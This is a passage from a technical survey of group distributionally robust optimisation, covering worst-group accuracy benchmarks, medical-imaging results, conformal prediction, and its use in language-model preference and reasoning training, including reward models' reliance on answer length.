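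They also tested pairing an answer with its paraphrase and labelling the two a tie. These pairs did better than no tie pairs, but Crome's unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. A third design, which rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, gave the best results on reWordBench. Paraphrasing may accidentally change the content. If a paraphrase drops a necessary warning from a medical answer, the tie label teaches the reward model that the warning doesn't matter.

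## Results across benchmarks and in medical imaging

Most scores in the earlier sections come from researchers who were introducing a method and chose their own datasets, baselines and tuning. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

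They distinguish four kinds of shift between training and test data:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the class in training but not in the test.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are rare in training.
- Class imbalance: some classes are rare in training.
- Attribute generalisation: the test contains attribute values that never occur in training.

Bayes' theorem shows where these shifts enter a prediction. With $x_{\text{core}}$ for the core features of an input and $a$ for its attributes,

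$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

Class imbalance changes the last factor, and the other shifts act through the middle one. Suppose a bird's appearance makes the two classes equally likely, and the background matches the class in 95% of training images whatever the bird looks like. If the bird is on water, the middle factor for "waterbird" is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. If appearance alone makes a bird 99% likely to be a waterbird, a land background lowers the probability to 84%. When backgrounds no longer depend on the class, the factor should be 1, but a model fitted to the training data still applies the factor from that data.

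### Which shifts the methods helped with

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the algorithms no attribute labels for training or validation. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, so the results listed under group DRO are for DRO over classes, which minimises the highest class loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for some of the methods and datasets. Living17 contains photographs of animals, with subtypes in the test images that are absent from training, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

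| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Living17 | CheXpert | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 27.7 | 41.7 | 59.9 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 27.3 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 28.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 66.8 | 31.4 | 74.3 | 64.3 |
| DRO over classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 31.1 | 74.7 | 64.5 |
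| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 26.3 | 75.8 | 66.2 |

Yang and colleagues found consistent gains on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance, little improvement under attribute imbalance, and generally worse results than average-loss training under attribute generalisation. The gains were uneven across datasets. DRO over classes gained 4.6 points on average, but CheXpert alone accounted for 60% of that, and the mean gain on the other 11 datasets was 2.0 points.

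To find out which part of the network benefits, they balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the layers that produce the features. Balancing the last layer's data added 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. Balancing the data for the features made almost no difference in either case, but it added 1.1 points under attribute imbalance, where changing the last layer had no effect. Under attribute generalisation, both changes lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. So the features from average-loss training were adequate on Waterbirds but are not for every shift. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

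When Yang and colleagues supplied attribute labels for the training data, group DRO improved greatly, while methods that don't use such labels did not. Their main table therefore gives little evidence of how well group DRO performs with the right groups.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Idrissi and colleagues had shown that selecting models by average validation accuracy substantially lowers worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested selection by worst-class accuracy, which also needs no attribute labels. The table shows how many points lower worst-group accuracy was under each criterion than with an ideal choice of model. MIMIC-CXR is another set of chest X-rays, MIMICNotes involves predicting death from clinical notes, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

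| Criterion | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

This improvement is easy to make, but it works best when the spurious feature or the imbalance hurts one class more than the other. In the Waterbirds training data, the background rule is right for 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, and the bird rule is right for 90% of each. On validation data with the same proportions, selecting by worst-class accuracy would favour the background rule, as would selecting by average accuracy. On MetaShift, the only one of the six datasets whose sole shift is a spurious correlation, the two criteria differed by only 0.4 points.

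### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. On representative datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model flags 60 of them and 20 healthy people, so its accuracy is 60% on the sick and 98% on the healthy, and 75% of its alarms are correct. A second model flags 90 sick and 180 healthy people, so its accuracy is 90% on the sick and 80% on the healthy. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but only a third of the second model's alarms are correct. A hospital might still prefer the second model for screening, but worst-group accuracy alone would not show the 180 false alarms.

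### When the source of a text predicts its label

A later benchmark was less favourable to group DRO. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared average-loss training with 17 other methods on texts from two sources. The tasks were to detect hate speech, find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, and use clinical notes to predict death. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label. The test reversed these proportions.

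Mean worst-group accuracy was 57% for both average-loss training and group DRO. Discarding texts until source and label were unrelated raised it to 65%, and repeating texts instead raised it to 64%. For predicting death, worst-group accuracy was 37% with average-loss training, 36% with group DRO and 47% with discarding texts, so even the best of the three was wrong on more than half of its worst group.

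These scores may reflect the choice of groups more than group DRO itself. If each group had a single source and a single label, changing the groups' proportions would not change the accuracy within any of them. Yet Tan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the strength of the shift, so their groups were presumably whole sources. If group DRO used the same groups, it could not break the link between source and label, for the reason Alloula and colleagues found when they grouped X-rays by pacemaker alone.

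Performance after the shift varied almost linearly with the size of the shift, and worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not predict it. Tan and colleagues recommend measuring a model on test sets with several strengths of correlation before using it.

Unequal groups can work nearly as well as equal ones. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier on normally distributed features for many mixtures of four groups. Training on equal groups gave 92.1% on a balanced test, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from equal. Someone collecting more data may therefore get most of the benefit without making the groups the same size.

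### Eight training images in a minority group

Delzer and Bender tested the methods with far less data and stronger correlations. For each of four tasks, they made two datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the first, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of images. In the second, the feature was evenly split within one class but had the same value in 98% of the images in the other class. In both, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a naturally occurring spurious feature for their stage of growth.

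They first trained a small network on average loss, then applied five corrections to that same network. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting were two of them. The other three start from explanations of the model's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction, but retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a change along it.
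- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images to the training data.

The table shows their average test results in per cent. Every method had correct group labels except CFKD, which needs none. The medical datasets are Follicles and the two versions of Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the spurious feature is the hospital's colour cast.

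| Method | Mean over groups, nine datasets | Worst group, nine datasets | Worst group, three medical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 | 33.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 35.8 | 51.4 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 | 65.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 | 49.6 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than deep feature reweighting on seven of the nine datasets, but higher mean accuracy over groups on only five. It trailed RR-ClArC and CFKD overall but had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on the medical images. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 42.1% for the uncorrected model and 36.2% for CFKD. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images but could not tell what had gone wrong with CFKD.

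The experimental design put both older methods, group DRO and deep feature reweighting, at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it began with a trained one. On seven of the nine datasets, that network already classified every training image correctly, so its group losses were close to zero and group DRO had little to correct. Deep feature reweighting works best on held-out images, but here it had to reuse 32 training images that the network usually classified perfectly. It did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them.

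CFKD, however, received information that the other methods didn't. A model trained on a version of the data with equal groups judged the edited images in place of a human expert. The results show what CFKD can do with reliable judgements, but they aren't an equal comparison of the methods.

### Two validation images cannot rank models

Delzer and Bender kept the model with the highest mean accuracy over the four validation groups. With two images in a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and one image changes the mean over the groups by 12.5 points. A model with a true accuracy of 30% on the group has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly, so in a search over 100 such models with independent errors, about nine would do so. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong.

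The more settings a method has, the greater the risk of choosing a poor combination by chance. On one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC performed best on validation data when applied at the first layer of the network, but best on test data at the sixth. On Follicles, Delzer and Bender's rule selected a P-ClArC model with a mean group accuracy of 76.6%, although changing one setting would have raised it to 81.1%. For group DRO, they tuned little more than the penalty strength, which probably helps explain its steadier results.

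They also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by the parts that influenced the model's prediction. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly after a person had drawn the clusters by hand. In the worst case, only 20% of the images it assigned to a minority group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17 fell from 75.6% to 38.6%.

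### Skin lesions

A group of medical images can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to a spurious feature, and group DRO may then give more weight to the wrong group. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues observed this on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023). The task was to separate malignant from benign lesions, and the spurious feature was a bandage. Three of the groups in the training data had about 5,000 images each, but the group of malignant lesions with a bandage had only 100, which the researchers made by pasting bandages onto photographs.

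Group DRO raised the weights of the two groups without bandages but not the weight of the rare group. Because the algorithm doesn't weight groups by size, the network fitted the 100 rare images quickly, their training loss fell, and the weight moved to other groups. Kumar and colleagues then added the group adjustment from Sagawa and colleagues. With a constant of 1, it adds 0.10 to the loss of the rare group and about 0.014 to the loss of each other group. Once the training losses were small, this difference dominated, so the rare group received most of the weight. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

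| Method | Malignant with bandage | Worst group | Mean over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 55.6 | 55.6 | 80.3 |
| Fixed equal group weights | 59.3 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 76.3 | 76.0 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO with adjustment | 80.3 | 78.6 | 86.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 86.5 | 75.8 | 87.1 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | 81.3 | 80.0 | 86.3 |

The adjustment corrected the weights and added four points on the rare group. But group DRO had already gained 20.7 points while giving more weight to the wrong groups, and fixed equal weights gained only 3.7 points. The final weights therefore can't explain most of group DRO's advantage, and Kumar and colleagues don't isolate what does.

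Their own method combines group DRO with a second classifier trained to detect bandages from the network's features. They train the network to make this classifier fail, then refit the last layer on balanced data. Without group DRO, the second classifier did not remove the information about bandages from the network's features for benign images with bandages, perhaps because that information still helped with the main task.

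Just Train Twice failed here at its first step, which selects the images the first model misclassified. Only 1% to 3% of those images showed malignant lesions with a bandage. The rest were mostly difficult for other reasons.

Kumar and colleagues' second dataset, Fitzpatrick, contains three classes of skin condition and six skin types, which make 18 groups. It has no artificial cue, but cancer is less common among the training images of darker skin. Group DRO with the adjustment raised the AUC for cancer on the two darkest skin types from 0.81 to 0.88. The AUC for non-neoplastic conditions (those that are not growths) on those skin types fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and the average AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

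The mean gap between the best and worst skin types within a class narrowed from 0.149 to 0.082, partly because performance fell on groups that had been doing well. The lowest AUC among the 18 groups rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. The group with the lowest AUC was not one that the correlation was expected to harm, so removing the correlation would not necessarily have helped it.

### Chest X-rays and new hospitals

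The X-ray results from Yang and colleagues also depend on what causes the errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, again without attribute labels. CXRMultisite combines X-rays from several sites, and the site is related to the diagnosis.

| Method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 41.7 | 68.6 | 50.1 |
| Class resampling | 74.3 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
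| DRO over classes | 74.7 | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 75.8 | 67.1 | 60.8 |

The large gain on CheXpert comes mainly from correcting class imbalance, since simple class resampling achieved nearly all of it. CheXpert is also the kind of dataset where Yang and colleagues warn that high worst-group accuracy can come with low precision. On MIMIC-CXR, which has attribute imbalance but little class imbalance, the same methods lost about a point.

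None of these medical tests used a hospital that was absent from training. The test data for Camelyon17 came from the same two hospitals as the training data, in different proportions, and Tan and colleagues also trained and tested on the same sources. A new hospital is a harder case because it may have a scanner or a patient population that no mixture of the training groups contains, so group DRO's uncertainty set doesn't cover it. The closest evidence comes from the broad benchmark, where the methods gave no overall gain on attribute generalisation.

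### Changing the decision after training

A model may not need retraining if its errors come mostly from a badly placed threshold. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiply the model's score for each class by a fixed factor and predict the class with the highest result. They choose the factors using validation data with group labels. A second version sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and gives each cluster its own factors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

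| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 34.5 | 76.3 | 54.5 |
| With one set of factors | 82.8 | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| With factors for each cluster | 87.2 | 89.3 | 67.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| Group DRO with factors for each cluster | 90.0 | 90.8 | 69.6 |

On CelebA, one set of factors recovers about 90% of group DRO's gain. The average-loss model classifies too many blond people as "not blond", and a higher factor for "blond" corrects this for both men and women. On Waterbirds, one set recovers less than half of the gain, because the model mistakes waterbirds on land for landbirds and landbirds on water for waterbirds. A higher factor for "waterbird" reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. If a model used only the background, no single set of factors could help, since all images on land would still get the same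 prediction. Separate factors for each cluster can work because clusters of features tend to reflect backgrounds, so the threshold can differ between land and water.

Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each measure, so the best worst-group accuracy and the best average accuracy may come from different factors. The method needs few labels. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, about 200 images, one set of factors still reached 79.2%, although results varied widely between runs. The version with clusters fell to 60.4%.

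Post-processing also improved group DRO, but by only one to three points. The benefits of the two approaches overlap a good deal, so comparing group DRO with an average-loss model without adjusting that model's threshold will overstate the value of robust training.

### Prediction sets for the worst group

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one. It scores how poorly each candidate label fits the input, then chooses a threshold so that the correct label's score falls below it for, say, 90% of a calibration set. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores below the threshold. The set should contain, or "cover", the correct label about 90% of the time, but this holds only on average over all groups.

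In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found that prediction sets from an average-loss classifier on CLIP features contained the correct label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. A small group hardly affects the average. If the worst group makes up 2.5% of the data and has 51% coverage, the other groups need only 91% coverage for the total to reach 90%.

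They tested a separate threshold for each group as a remedy. For an image on land, the method uses the threshold for waterbirds on land to decide whether to include "waterbird" in the set, and the threshold for landbirds on land to decide whether to include "landbird". The correct label is therefore always compared with its own group's threshold. The table shows worst-group coverage on Waterbirds, in per cent, for features from four pretrained networks. The last two columns show the difference in points between the best and worst training methods, which included average-loss training, deep feature reweighting, subsampling and group DRO on the last layer.

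| Features | Average loss, shared threshold | Average loss, group thresholds | Range, shared threshold | Range, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 |
| CLIP | 50.9 | 85.4 | 35.8 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 81.8 | 88.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7 | 86.5 | 21.7 | 0.7 |

Group thresholds closed most of the gap under every training method. With one shared threshold, robust training mattered, and deep feature reweighting on CLIP features reached 85.0%, about the same as group thresholds without robust training. When Octadion and colleagues trained whole ResNet-50 networks, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8%. Coverage again varied by 24.9 points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by only 0.4 points with group thresholds.

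The procedure guarantees near-equal coverage by design, but this doesn't make a poor classifier accurate. A set that includes both kinds of bird covers the correct label but gives the user no information. For the average-loss model on CLIP features, group thresholds increased the mean size of the worst group's sets from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, so at least 28% of those sets contained both. With the best robust training method, the mean size was 1.16. Robust training still has a role in making the sets informative, because it gave the worst group smaller sets than average-loss training in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison, though the evidence in each was weak.

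Group thresholds also require knowing the background of each new image, which a model trained with group DRO does not need. Octadion and colleagues predicted the background from the image's features, and coverage was within two points of that achieved with the true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of setting and training method. In CelebA the attribute is gender, so this method would have to guess the gender of each person photographed. Octadion and colleagues advise against this where a system would store or disclose the guess, or use it in decisions about individuals.

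## Worst-group training of language models

Group DRO reduces reliance on a spurious feature only if reweighting the groups can break the feature's link with the label. In language model training, the groups are usually topics, data sources, annotators or difficulty levels, and reweighting those mostly serves other purposes.

### Topics and data sources

The early uses concerned models that predict text. Oren and colleagues used their ten topics to help a model cope with a change in the proportions of news and reviews. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie and colleagues used group DRO to decide how much text a language model should see from each source, such as Wikipedia, books or computer code. They first trained a small reference model to measure how hard each source is to predict. They then trained a second small model with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model, and averaged the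 source weights over the run. They used ordinary training for the final model, which had 8 billion parameters, on text sampled in proportion to those averaged weights. It needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of a model trained on the default mixture.

That is a gain in efficiency, but if encyclopaedia articles and web pages contained the same misleading cue, changing their shares of the training data would not remove it.

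### Annotators and countries

After learning to predict text, a language model usually trains on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big),$$

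where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before preference training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest mean loss among groups of annotators or among tasks. Their algorithm is nearly the same as group DRO. The difference is that they draw examples in proportion to group size and scale up the losses of small groups to compensate. Their convergence guarantee again requires a convex loss, which in practice means training only the last layer.

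The method was tested on Gemma-2B with survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country, the preferred answer was the most popular option there, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Training used a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Adding group weights to this loss lowered the worst country's loss and raised its accuracy. The weights rose for the two countries on which the model had done worst before preference training.

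Their simulations separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty. Fixed inverse-size weights did almost as well as adaptive ones when two groups differed only in size. When the groups were equal in size but not in difficulty, fixed weights changed nothing, while adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss. In some of these simulations, however, the squared-loss version overfitted and chose worse actions than it did without group weights.

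The right answer in this test depends on the country, so the country is not a spurious feature like the background in Waterbirds, which a good classifier ignores. The method addresses unequal treatment of the groups.

### Uncertainty sets around preference data

Other researchers use uncertainty sets without groups. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models on 400,000 preference pairs and limited the distribution shift by total variation distance. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can move a fifth of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to those with the highest. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the radius up to 0.2 and then fell. Four subsets of the reasoning tasks improved, one by 23.4% and the others by 2.4% to 5.5%.

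Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply the idea to the language model itself. Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on REBEL, which turns preference training into regression. The current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a reward model $r$ scores them. The updated model $\pi$ then minimises

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(a_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(a_2 \mid x)}\Big] - \big[r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

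Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second. The loss is then zero if the update multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

DRO-REBEL minimises the worst-case mean of this loss over a Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared or Wasserstein set around each batch. The Kullback–Leibler version again uses exponential weights, and the chi-squared version ignores examples with losses below a threshold, much as CVaR does. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the examples. For linear rewards and a simple class of models, Sahu and Wells proved that the Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein versions need about as much data as ordinary training to approach their own best solution.

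They tested three shifts. In the smallest test, GPT-2 wrote text for a reward made up of 10% anger and 90% fear, and they then scored the text under every other mixture of the two. With the standard methods, the reward fell in a straight line as the mixture moved away from the one in training. Any fixed model must give a straight line here, because its mean reward is

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)F,$$

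where $A$ and $F$ are its mean scores for anger and fear and $\alpha$ is the share of anger. The chi-squared version kept a high reward throughout, so it must have scored well on both emotions. (Sahu and Wells also multiplied the two scores instead of adding them, with similar results.)

A larger test used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 objectives. The robust versions did better than the standard methods on three objectives that were not part of the training reward.

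The remaining test changed the dataset. Two Llama models were trained on answers to one set of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate set of human preferences. For each training prompt, ArmoRM chose the best and worst of ten answers. A test pair counts as a win if training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of wins.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
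|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO, Wasserstein set | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO, Kullback–Leibler set | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein set | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, Kullback–Leibler set | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared set | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Replacing DPO with REBEL gained about 2 points, and the chi-squared set added another 3 to 3.5. The reported margins of error are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the total gain is fairly clear, but the differences between the three robust versions of REBEL are not.

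None of this measures reliance on a spurious feature. If the reward model favours long answers, the regression target includes that preference. A language model that reproduced the rewards exactly would have zero loss on every example, and no reweighting could raise that loss, so DRO would not correct the length bias. Verbosity is one of ArmoRM's objectives, but Sahu and Wells did not include it in the five they measured. The HH-RLHF test could also miss reliance on length, because a model that relies on it will score well if longer answers tend to win in both datasets.

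### Groups by difficulty

Reinforcement learning has a "group" of its own, which has nothing to do with group DRO. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train models to reason, a group is a set of answers that the model samples for one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the set's mean, divided by the set's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. (Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO too, but there the letters stand for group robust preference optimisation.)

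Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combine GRPO with group DRO. Their DRO groups are ten bins of mathematics prompts, sorted by how often at least one of eight sampled answers has recently been correct. A prompt moves to another bin as the model gets better at it. For each bin $b$, the method keeps a running average $S_b$ of the mean loss $\bar\ell_b$ and turns it into a weight $\omega_b$:

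$$S_b \leftarrow 0.88\,S_b + 0.12\,\bar\ell_b, \qquad \omega_b = \exp(0.65\,S_b).$$

It then multiplies the advantages of all answers in the bin by this weight, capped at 15. Using the mean loss keeps common bins from gaining weight just because they contain more prompts.

These weights favour high-loss bins less strongly than those of Sagawa and colleagues, which grow with the sum of all past losses. Here, a bin whose average loss is 1 higher than another's gets only 1.9 times the weight, however long the difference lasts. Panaganti and colleagues describe the objective as a "soft" version of the worst group's loss. With ten bins and this step size, the objective can exceed the highest bin loss by up to 3.5.

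A high loss also doesn't mean the model usually fails. The advantages in each set of answers average to zero, so at the start of an update every prompt has a loss near zero, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, every advantage is zero, whatever the prompt's weight. This may help explain why, early in training, the weights favoured bins with higher success rates than the average prompt rather than the hardest ones.

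A separate method changes how many answers the model samples for each prompt in a bin, keeping the mean at four per prompt, without changing the prompt weights. To minimise the noise in the gradient, the number of answers should be proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. Two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9 would get two and six answers per prompt, which lowers the average noise variance from 1.25 to 1. The algorithm approximates this rule by trial and error.

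Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each run's best checkpoint answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | GRPO | With weighted bins | With reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, or 9% to 13% relative. Average accuracy over the eight answers also rose on all six benchmarks at every size, though the gains with weighted bins ranged from 0.05 to 12.6 points. In a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights.

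Reallocating answers worked about as well as weighting the bins, although it doesn't increase any group's weight in the objective. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing computation to where the model can still learn. Panaganti and colleagues did not systematically test generalisation to changes in the data distribution, and they write that it was not a main aim.

Difficulty could be a proxy for a spurious feature in some cases. If a cue gave the right answer to most prompts, the prompts where it gave the wrong answer would tend to fall into the harder bins, much as Just Train Twice finds such exceptions among a first model's errors. But those bins would also contain prompts whose mathematics is hard, and a higher score wouldn't show which kind of prompt the model had improved on.

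### Answer length and other known cues

Preference data do allow groups that target a spurious feature such as answer length. One group could hold the pairs in which the longer answer won, and the other the pairs in which the shorter one won. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) relabelled a dataset of summaries with a reward model, and the longer summary won in 61% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer summary would be right on 61% of all pairs, but on none in the group where the shorter one won.

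Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) object in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that DRO needs labels for the spurious attributes, which are often hard to get for preference data. This is an obstacle for flattery or tone, but less of one for length and much of formatting, which a program can measure.

A harder problem is that length may be related to quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguish two ways preference training comes to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may predict the winner directly, or it may be correlated with real differences in quality. Neither goes away with more data of the same kind. They address both by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature.

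Balancing by length removes the direct link between length and preference, but length can still correlate with quality. Suppose the better answer is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. It leads by 3 units of quality when it is longer and by 1 when it is shorter. Let the difference in length be 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The table compares two linear reward models with the same total squared weight.

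| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Lead when the longer answer wins | Lead when the shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO would choose the second model because its smallest lead is larger, but this would replace a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones.

The closest evidence from real preference data comes from balancing, which did about as well as group DRO on most of the standard datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) discarded preference pairs until, for example, the winner was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This lowered the correlation between reward and length but often also lowered the reward model's accuracy. The result was better on technical questions, where the reward model remained more accurate than chance and the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers that did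 better in comparisons.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* tested the effect of length more directly. It varied the share of training pairs won by the longer summary from 20% to 80%, and trained five reward models on subsets with different shares. The language model then learned from the most pessimistic of the five. This method takes the worst case over reward models, which may all share a bias, rather than over groups of pairs.

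Other methods do not use a worst-case objective over groups. The method in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) trains the language model itself. It divides the data automatically and reduces the differences in performance between the resulting groups, so it depends on which groups the division finds. Ye and colleagues instead change the training of the reward model, penalising the squared correlation between the reward and measured features such as length or tone. They report that accuracy improved on new kinds of preference data and that language models trained with these rewards relied less on shortcuts. However, when longer answers really are better, a correct reward would be correlated with length, and the penalty would count against it.

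*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested sycophantic phrasing by adding it to the data. Its reward model was 1.7 points less accurate on familiar kinds of prompt, and 1.1 points less accurate on others, than when trained on unaltered data. Unlike the difficulty bins and the country groups, this test measures reliance on a named cue.

Worst-group training may miss part of the problem even when the training pairs are divided into the right groups. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the reward implied by a DPO model correlates only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on answers the trained model writes itself. Those answers can lie outside every mixture of the training groups, so a worst-group score on held-out preference pairs could look good while the model's own answers keep getting longer.
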